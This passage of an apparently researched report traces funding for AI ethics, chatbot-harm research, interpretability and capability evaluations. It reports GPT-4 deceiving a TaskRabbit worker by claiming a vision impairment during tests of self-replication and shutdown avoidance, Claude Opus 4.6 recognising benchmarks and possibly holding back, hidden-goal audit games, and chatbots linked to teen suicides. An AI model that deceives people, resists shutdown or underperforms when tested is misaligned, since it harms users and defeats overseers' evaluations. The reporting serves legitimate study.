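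Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from 1,270 photographs of politicians. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) lists the politicians' countries as Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by gender and by a skin-type scale used in dermatology, then tested how well commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified their gender. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Random guessing would give 50%. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

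Skin colour may not have caused the programs' errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) altered the skin tone in photographs and found that this alone made little difference, which suggests that other facial features were involved. Whatever the cause, the programs were still less accurate for darker-skinned women. The study is only indirect evidence about wrongful arrests, because police use face recognition to identify individuals, which is a different task from classifying gender.

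The figures changed a little as people repeated them. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a gap of up to 34% between lighter and darker people, but the original test compared darker-skinned women with lighter-skinned men. A single striking number was easy to remember and gave the companies a target. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5%, while IBM's was still about 17%.

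### Money and organisations from 2017 to 2021

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund started in January 2017 with $27 million. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, pledged $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, added $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center were the main academic partners.

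Funding for the broader subject of AI ethics passed the $10 million marker eight months after "Machine Bias", and it came from several independent donors from the start. The fund covered bias along with other topics, such as how AI affects news and how companies should answer for automated decisions. It is also unclear whether ProPublica's story prompted the pledges, since the White House had held public workshops on AI in mid-2016 and the donors knew the technology industry well. The story probably helped by giving people a common example to discuss.

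Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017 to study the social effects of AI. In February 2018 the workshops on fairness grew into a full conference, where Buolamwini and Gebru presented their results. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed to spend up to $10 million each on fairness research over three years. By then Amazon was facing criticism of its face-analysis software.

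Google had meanwhile set up an ethics team under Margaret Mitchell, and Gebru joined in 2018 as its co-leader. The team gave AI ethics researchers salaries and the standing of a leading AI company, but Google also controlled what they published. In late 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Thousands of people inside and outside the company signed a protest letter. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

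On 2 December 2021, a year after leaving Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. Her dismissal had drawn far more attention than the disputed paper would probably have drawn on its own, and these foundations could now pay for the same kind of research outside a technology company. The total was small, though, at about an eighth of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

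### The Humanity AI coalition

Ten American foundations launched a much bigger programme, Humanity AI, on 14 October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation announced $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. Other members include Ford, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. Part of the money goes into a shared fund, and the foundations give the rest through their own programmes. Outsiders can't easily tell which of those grants the foundations would have made anyway.

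The shared fund has so far moved slowly. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first round, which the Mellon Foundation's announcement of the same title (2026) dates to 12 May. Only $8 million of the $18 million had recipients. Ten organisations, including AI Now and DAIR, got $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will consult communities about AI, starting in public libraries. The coalition set aside the other $10 million for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) announced on 10 September.

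Bias is now a small part of this agenda. The coalition's security theme mentions automated decisions about credit and lending, and one of the May grants supports civil-rights advocacy. But Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) accepts projects on education, work, and the arts and humanities, so a project on risk scores in court would not easily fit. The foundations that once backed researchers studying discrimination have moved towards the broader question of how much say ordinary people have over AI.

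The ten foundations' $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year. Coefficient alone counted $351 million for AI safety in 2025.

### Did civil-rights programmes do the work?

A sceptic of journalism's power could reply that bias attracted funding easily because funders already cared about discrimination. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) describes Ford as known for social justice and MacArthur as a leading backer of criminal-justice reform. Their staff already believed it was wrong to jail black people on worse evidence than white people. They only had to learn that software could contribute to this, and could then make a grant under an existing programme. Concerns about losing control of AI fitted no existing programme, and no academic field was responsible for them.

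This reply has considerable merit. ProPublica depended on philanthropy, and one of its funders, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, had developed a rival risk tool for courts. Foundations had therefore helped pay for both risk scoring and the newsroom that criticised it before either had anything to do with the field of AI ethics.

Civil-rights funders' programmes do not explain why large sums first appeared in 2017. Ford and MacArthur had worked on civil rights for decades, and civil-rights groups had published their principles on big data in 2014, but neither foundation donated to the January 2017 fund. That money came mostly from people and institutions close to technology and the media. Civil-rights funders were more prominent at DAIR in 2021 and at Humanity AI in 2025, and their programmes gave the concern lasting support.

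### The lawsuits over chatbots

Harm to young chatbot users is a newer test of the same route. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in 2022. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024, and two families in Texas sued that December. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

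In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint, which drew on his saved conversations with ChatGPT, alleged that the chatbot had mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Raine's father and Garcia testified to the US Senate in September. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, most of them on behalf of adults.

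The companies changed their products while the cases were still in court. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November.

Legislators acted almost as fast. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship, to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not human. California's law, which Garcia had campaigned for, took effect in January 2026. It also requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows to be children, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Neither law funds research, but from 2027 California's will require companies to report how they handle suicidal users, using evidence-based ways of measuring suicidal thinking, so somebody has to develop and check those methods.

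California's governor vetoed a stricter bill sponsored by the children's charity Common Sense Media. The charity then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals (Common Sense Media, 2026). The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children and restricted chatbots that encourage emotional dependence.

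### Who pays for research on young users

Four months later the charity opened a Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute will test the AI products that children use most and publish the results, work that Common Sense Media (2026) compares to crash tests for cars. Its starting budget is $20 million a year, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Its funders are Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and private donors. The institute's website also lists the Hewlett and Bezos Family foundations.

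That budget would take the concern past the $10 million marker in one year. The other commitments are smaller, and most come from OpenAI.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Research on AI and mental health, all ages | Up to $2M | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Youth safety projects in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | €500,000 | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Youth AI Safety Institute | $20M a year | Companies, foundations and private donors |
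| July 2026 | Youth safety research at Harvard | Undisclosed | Fund set up by Common Sense Media |
| September 2026 | Research on AI and teenagers' development | $5M | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Tools to measure risks and benefits for children | $2M | OpenAI |

The publicly disclosed amounts total just under $30 million if the institute's first year is counted in full. The Harvard project is at the Berkman Klein Center, one of the two academic partners in the 2017 ethics fund. The center's *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* (2026) lists as a main aim better ways of testing AI products used by children.

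The OpenAI Foundation might become the largest funder. Zaremba wants its work on young people to begin with independent research on when AI helps or harms their development. The foundation has not set a separate budget for this work, so the total for its resilience programme cannot count as youth funding. Fortune (2026) reports that the foundation's earlier grants, $40.5 million announced in December 2025, were for community nonprofits working on AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity.

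The lawsuits probably did not produce all of this money, but they plausibly explain why AI companies contributed and when. OpenAI opened its mental-health competition on 1 December 2025, three months after the Raine family sued and less than four weeks after the seven further suits, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Common Sense Media, a charity that has rated children's media for 23 years, would probably have taken an interest in chatbots without any court case, since it says that more than half of American teenagers regularly chat with AI companions.

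The $2 million mental-health programme attracted more than 1,000 applications, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025).

Company funding creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) promises to choose projects whose findings will be credible whether or not they favour AI companies. But OpenAI's own experts and advisers choose the projects, studies of ChatGPT may get preference, and researchers do not have to publish. The November commitment has better terms. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* says that researchers will control their conclusions and that even negative results will be published. Common Sense Media also controls what its institute publishes, and bars current employees of its funders from the advisory board. Losing the support of several AI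 companies would still hurt the organization, and outsiders do not know what share of the budget they provide.

Counting from the event that drew attention, chatbot harm led to an institute no faster than algorithmic bias had. The institute opened about 18 months after Garcia sued, and AI Now opened about 18 months after "Machine Bias" was published. Chatbot harm looks faster because it went from a new product to a funded institute in less than four years, while academics had written about biased software for two decades before the 2017 fund.

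### What a named victim can do

People can sue over harm they have suffered, but not over a catastrophe that has not happened. Lawyers in cases like Garcia's often work for a share of any damages, so the families could sue without a foundation grant. A court can force a company to respond, whereas AI researchers could ignore the Singularity Institute for more than ten years. A grieving parent can also give clear testimony to legislators, who can regulate chatbots for teenagers without deciding whether machines will ever become smarter than people.

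Measurement showed that Borden's case was part of a pattern, and it let outsiders check whether a company had improved. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had no comparable test for whether its grants were making a future AI system safer.

Individual victims and statistics were less effective at changing the institutions involved. Eric Loomis, whose eight-and-a-half-year sentence followed a high COMPAS score, challenged the use of the score in court. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence and let judges keep using COMPAS, provided they see written warnings about its limits. According to the Museum of Failure's exhibition page *COMPAS*, many places still use such tools. Microsoft could fix its face software in months because it wanted accuracy anyway, but courts had no technical fix that would satisfy both ideas of fairness.

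Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused those deaths. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. That estimate does not distinguish people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already in danger or people it helped. Finding out whether chatbots cause harm requires studies that follow teenagers over time, and OpenAI expects only early findings from its teen research by spring 2027.

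## Interpretability, a field grown inside AI laboratories

ProPublica showed that COMPAS made unequal errors without knowing how the program calculated its scores. Testing from outside works well for failures that someone has thought to look for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its outputs, partly in the hope of finding failures nobody thought of. AI companies paid for most of the early research through ordinary salaries, and the first sizeable grants came two years after the field's best-known text.

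### Wheels, cars and curves

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Large models have billions of weights. Training adjusts them automatically until the outputs are good, and no programmer chooses them. Engineers can therefore print out every number in a finished network and still not know why it works.

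*Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021), part of an Open Philanthropy funding call, with text by the researcher Chris Olah, gives a simple example from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons is active when there is a wheel in the picture, and another, in a later layer, is active when there is a car. Because cars have wheels at the bottom, the weights connecting the first neuron to the second are positive only there, so a wheel higher up does not raise the car neuron's output. Researchers call "wheel" and "car" features, and the neurons and weights that link them a circuit.

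An explanation of how part of a neural network works can sound convincing and still be wrong. One strict test is to write the weights by hand from the explanation alone and check whether the result behaves like the original. By 2021 researchers had roughly managed this for InceptionV1's curve-detecting circuits, which have about 50,000 weights. They understood about 30% of the network's neurons, far more than in any other modern network. The largest language models already had more than a million times as many weights as the curve circuits.

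Many neurons are also active for several unrelated things. If an auditor checking a network for bias finds that a "female" neuron raises the output of a "nurse" neuron and lowers that of a "doctor" neuron, the meaning is fairly clear. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees raises the output of one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the auditor can't conclude much. One theory is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Much of the later research has tried to separate these features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split the first one's activity into simpler pieces.

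People who feared losing control of AI had a particular reason to want interpretability. Bostrom had warned in *Superintelligence* that a system might behave well only while its developers were testing it. More behavioural tests would not expose the problem, but someone who could read the system's circuits might find that it represented a statement as false and produced it anyway.

### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

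Olah began studying the insides of image networks at Google and later moved to OpenAI. In March 2020 his group there began a series of articles called "Circuits" with *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. *Zoom In* argued that neural networks contain meaningful features, that intelligible circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The last claim made it worth paying people to study a small, old network, since their findings might carry over to newer ones. According to a forum post also titled *Zoom In*, the group was already called the Clarity team at OpenAI.

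In 2021 Olah became one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. That December, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind language models such as GPT-3. All 25 of the paper's authors were at Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy had invited proposals on alignment and deep learning in October, offering up to $1 million over two years for each project. In the interpretability section, Olah asked for research that maps a network's weights to algorithms a person can understand. He was open to other ideas but thought the best work would most likely be "in a similar vein to Circuits". Open Philanthropy's grants therefore helped spread the laboratories' research agenda to universities. A company researcher made the case for that agenda, which a champion inside the foundation would normally do.

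Explainable AI, an older and broader subject, had already attracted grants. Veloso's award in the 2015 competition was for systems that explain their decisions. But a system can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision, and interpretability researchers wanted to see the underlying computation.

### Counting the papers and the grants

By one keyword count, the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability and closely related methods rose from about 69 in 2021 to 125 in 2023 and 657 in 2025. The same analysis found only about $1 million in itemised grants for the subject, and 37 times as much research attention as that money would predict. If this were right, laboratories would have paid for nearly all of the research.

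Funders' pages show that the grant total is much too low. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* describes a single award of $1,095,017, which alone exceeds it. Nine interpretability grants add up to $5.6 million, including the $230,000 listed in Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, which reproduces the funder's description.

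| Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, for Nora Belrose and researchers she hires | $2,642,273 | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University, for David Bau's research | $1,095,017 | Open Philanthropy |
| Atticus Geiger's research group | $737,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University, November 2022 | $562,128 | Open Philanthropy |
| Leap Labs | $230,000 | Longterm Wiki |
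| Northeastern University, September 2023 | $116,072 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI, for a more interpretable alternative to the transformer | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Neel Nanda, for independent research | $70,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI, for an earlier project | $50,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The 2021 call produced more funding. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, six of them under interpretability, and a total of $16.6 million awarded in April 2022. It does not give individual amounts, but if all 24 received equal shares, the six got about $4.2 million.

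In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern an even larger sum, $9 million, for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform on which researchers can examine the computations inside large language models. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that Bau leads the project.

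Together these come to about $19 million. Using that figure instead of $1 million reduces the 37-fold excess to about twofold. The totals for other subjects probably omit grants too, which would make the true excess somewhat larger. By this count, interpretability passed the $10 million marker with the NSF award, four years after "Zoom In". OpenAI was already paying a team to do the work when "Zoom In" came out, so salaries came before grants. But grants eventually mattered more than the $1 million figure implies.

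More philanthropic money has followed, but nobody outside Open Philanthropy can say how much. Its *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 2025 and listed 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading "model transparency".

### Where the people came from

Grants for training are easy to overlook because funders classify them by activity. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.04 million to ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering to people entering alignment work, and classified the funding as "capacity building", according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* shows that it classified support for MATS, which gives newcomers a research mentor, as growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Both programmes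 prepare people for many kinds of alignment research, so only part of this money counts as interpretability funding. Geiger's grant was more specific and also paid for free course materials and a mentorship scheme.

FAR.AI is even harder to classify. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a $28.7 million grant over three years for research, internships, fellowships and a governance team, but gives no separate figure for interpretability. The grant appears to make up most of the roughly $30 million FAR.AI raised in 2025, which means the group depends on one funder more than its long list of backers suggests.

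Interpretability suited beginners. Olah recommended searching for new features and circuits as a starter project, because a newcomer could reliably find one and end up with "a fairly interesting result". Several of the "Circuits" articles came with code that readers could run. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of sparse autoencoders, so outsiders no longer had to train their own. A student could write a respectable paper without a company's computers, which probably explains much of the growth in papers.

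### Investors arrive

Goodfire, a start-up that sells tools for inspecting and changing AI models, raised $207 million in three rounds, about 11 times the total of the grants counted above. It first raised a $7 million seed round. Less than a year after its founding, it raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A*. It raised a further $150 million on 5 February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

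Venture money comes with different conditions. Goodfire's investors expect a return, so the company needs customers, and customers may care more about reducing a model's mistakes than about detecting whether it conceals its goals. Still, some of the money supports open research, including a Goodfire fellowship programme. Investors and donors also overlap. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Eric Schmidt among the backers of the company's latest funding round, which valued it at $1.25 billion. His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, funds interpretability through grants.

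OpenAI then considered paying more than four times that valuation, a sum no grant programme could match. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations in the summer of 2026 between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman. The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

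### Inspecting models before release

By 2026 companies were using interpretability to help check models before release. Anthropic had practised in 2025 with an audit game, in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others had to discover it. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 it used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into readable text. The text indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, evaluators who read only its answers could have missed this and trusted the benchmark too much.

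On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Goodfire is an awkward choice because OpenAI had recently considered buying it and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, owns part of it. OpenAI's protocols do include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

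### What a salary buys, and what it costs

A laboratory can let its employees look inside its newest models, which a foundation cannot offer. When NSF announced its 2024 grant, it described a transparent platform for studying leading language models as "currently unavailable in academia". Many such models have more than 100 billion weights, so even running one takes more computing power than most university groups have. The new platform helps with that, but it gives access to open models, which anyone may download. An academic who wants to examine an unreleased Claude or GPT model still needs the company's permission.

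Laboratory jobs also last longer than most grants and pay better. Nanda had been a main author of the Anthropic paper, and his $70,000 grant for independent research would cover about a year of modest pay, with little left for computing. If a laboratory spends $500,000 a year on each interpretability researcher, including computing (a guess, and probably a low one), a team of ten would cost as much in four years as all the grants counted above. Several companies have had such teams, so laboratory salaries have very likely remained a larger source of money than grants.

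Researchers who leave an AI laboratory keep some of its prestige. In Goodfire's announcement of its $50 million funding round, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, the lead investor, praised a team "drawn from OpenAI and Google DeepMind".

In return, the company decides what its researchers study, what they may publish and whether their team continues. Google's dispute with Gebru had already shown this. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. A foundation can lose interest too, but it usually pays out the grants it has already made. EleutherAI's grant runs for four years.

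Interpretability could probably survive the closure of any one team, because employers compete for its researchers. Olah took his research programme from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Nick Cammarata, who worked on "Circuits" with him at OpenAI, is now at Goodfire. The crash in AI valuations that Chen asked about would be more dangerous, because it would hurt the laboratories and start-ups as well as the philanthropists.

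### Did laboratories spot a promising field or create one?

The early "Circuits" work gave laboratories a reason to hire interpretability researchers, since people in the field had taken apart pieces of a working network and could explain what they found. But Anthropic's case is weak evidence of how an impartial employer would have judged that work, because Olah co-founded the company and did not need to persuade a sceptical manager that his subject deserved a team.

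Most of the growth in interpretability papers came in 2024 and 2025. The keyword count rose only from 69 in 2021 to 81 in 2022, soon after Anthropic's team appeared, which suggests that the jobs alone did not make the field fashionable. Between 2021 and 2025, interpretability papers grew nine- or tenfold, while papers on AI safety as a whole grew about elevenfold. Much of the apparent boom was therefore part of the general growth of AI safety, at a time when newcomers also had better courses and free tools.

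Confidence in the field exceeded its practical results. In the 2025 call, Open Philanthropy noted that applications had been limited and that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Investors valued Goodfire at over $1 billion the following year. In October 2026 Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review report on a 26,000-word essay by Cammarata, who argued that neural networks may be easier to read than people thought. Other researchers responded with praise and scepticism. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

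The dates best fit a mix of explanations. A few researchers believed in the subject early and had enough standing inside laboratories to build teams around it. Their employers' reputations then made it easier for funders and investors to back the field before its methods had proved useful. The 2026 audits provided some evidence that the methods were useful.

In its 2026 pilot, Schmidt Sciences is seeking methods that outperform baseline techniques at detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering them away from it. According to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, grants range from $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years, and Schmidt Sciences may invest significantly more if the pilot shows meaningful progress.

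## Tests for dangerous capabilities and the arrival of government money

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, and is now one of the outside groups that assess OpenAI's models. The GPT-4 test was a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to make a biological weapon. Testers need a task and a way to score it, but they don't have to understand how the model works internally. Companies paid for most of the early interpretability research, while governments have been the biggest funders of evaluations. Governments began funding them within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

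### How a test produces a score

The UK AI Security Institute uses a task called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Testers give the model a goal and some tools, then leave it to run commands and react to the results. They score each attempt by the number of steps completed, and they repeat the task because the same model's score may vary widely between attempts.

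Suppose a model reaches step 8 on its first attempt, step 16 on its second and step 32 on its third. Its average is about 19 steps, and it has completed the whole attack once in three attempts. A defender should worry more about the complete attack, because real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

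1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so later that month.

A success shows that the model can do the task under test conditions, which may be easier than those on a real network whose owners are watching for intruders. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. The last explanation is plausible given how often Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it was in a benchmark.

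### Policy advice before there was demand

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, received its founding grant nearly four years before ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. That was almost twice the foundation's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

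Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept improving quickly, and it wanted officials to have good advice when that happened. It also thought that national-security officials cared too much about staying ahead technologically, which does nothing to prevent accidents and may encourage arms races. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had made this argument in the report *Technology Roulette*, and the foundation had paid for outreach about it.

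Muehlhauser, formerly of MIRI, investigated the grant. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology and Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy itself. People with these backgrounds could get officials in Washington to listen to them about AI, which the early institutes could not have hoped to do.

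Open Philanthropy admitted that the grant might be premature, since the risks were speculative and nobody yet knew what to advise. It feared that CSET might attract regulation too early, and said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the Biden White House in early 2021, but the foundation gave CSET another $38.9 million that August, on top of $8 million in January. By its count, CSET had more than $100 million in funding for 2019 to 2025, employed more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Its next director, Dewey Murdick, called the first funding "basically a risk". With the grant, CSET also trained people for government, including Ben Buchanan, a member of its founding team who later advised the Biden White House on AI.

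Philanthropists put large sums into AI policy before most politicians took an interest. One tally of itemised grants for AI governance has only $0.4 million for 2018. By 2021 the yearly total was $3.6 million. It nearly tripled the next year, to $10.3 million, and 2023 brought $18.4 million. Those figures seem to show money following public attention, but the tally cannot include CSET, whose two grants in 2021 came to $46.9 million. With them, the 2021 total would be about $50 million, well above the 2023 figure. Even without CSET, the 2022 figure was already 26 times that of 2018, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022.

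### ARC Evals and GPT-4

In 2022 Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started an evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4, and the team tested whether the model could keep itself running by getting money, copying itself to new computers and avoiding shutdown.

The researchers put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. They gave it tasks it might need to do to survive independently, such as tricking a particular person into revealing a password or installing a language model on a new server. It could not do enough of them to survive on its own. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot,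 GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had helped it along, so the episode is better evidence that the model could deceive someone than that it could act alone.

The team did not test the final version and could not train the model further for these tasks, so its negative result was preliminary. The test was still useful to governments as a working example of a small outside group testing a leading model before release and the company publishing the result. The team later separated from its parent organisation and took the name METR in December 2023.

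### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

ChatGPT's launch had no particular victims, unlike the cases behind the chatbot lawsuits, but it attracted attention because ministers, officials and voters could try it for themselves. The order of events over the following year matters for understanding what led to the first government institute.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
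| 13 March 2023 | The UK government announces a taskforce on large AI models |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and describes ARC's test |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause |
| 24 April 2023 | The UK government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 30 May 2023 | Heads of AI companies sign a statement on extinction |
| 18 June 2023 | The UK government names the taskforce's chair |
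| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

Safety was at first a secondary purpose of the £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* promises "sovereign" British capability and wide adoption of AI. The money was meant for computing infrastructure and public-service procurement, and ministers hoped for faster diagnoses, less work for teachers and higher productivity. They presented safety chiefly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

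Eight weeks later the emphasis had changed. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* makes safety research a key focus for the months before a global summit. Hogarth, a technology investor, had written a newspaper essay that April warning of a race towards "God-like AI". He reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and had delegated authority to make quick decisions. AI companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth was in effect a champion with about $125 million of public money, more than twice CSET's founding grant.

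Two open letters appeared during these months. The first, from FLI, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no government imposed a pause. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentions this letter, which Musk signed, alongside the new money. The letter cannot have prompted the taskforce, because the government had announced it nine days before the letter appeared. The second, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it less than three weeks before Hogarth's appointment, so it is a more plausible influence on the turn towards safety.

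At a summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, which gave testers a standard to measure models against. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others also set up institutes.

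### What governments pay

The same tally of grants lists none for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million from then on, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Government programmes account for $76 million (79%), with the largest amount from Canada, followed by Australia, the United States and the EU's AI Office. Most of the non-government money comes from Schmidt Sciences and a fund that AI companies support.

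The jump from zero is partly due to how the tally classifies funding. ARC Evals had staff in 2022, so someone was paying for evaluations before 2024. The tally also counts Britain's £100 million as general support for the field. Counting it as evaluations funding would date the field's first $10 million to mid-2023, when Hogarth's taskforce took up safety research. However, several of the government sums are budgets spread over four or five years, so the rise looks larger than the increase in money that reached testers.

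Annual budgets give a better idea of what each institute can do.

| Country | Announced public money | Rough yearly amount in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100M in 2023, another £120M in October 2026 | $80M |
| United States | Up to $10M for fiscal 2026 | $10M |
| Canada | C$50M over five years | $7M |
| Australia | A$29.9M over four years | $5M |

The British yearly figure is inferred from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By that estimate, Britain spends more than three times as much as the other three countries combined, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

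Government funding is less directly exposed to a fall in AI share prices than the philanthropy that supports most AI safety work. But it depends on elections and ministers, as the American centre soon found.

### New names, different fortunes

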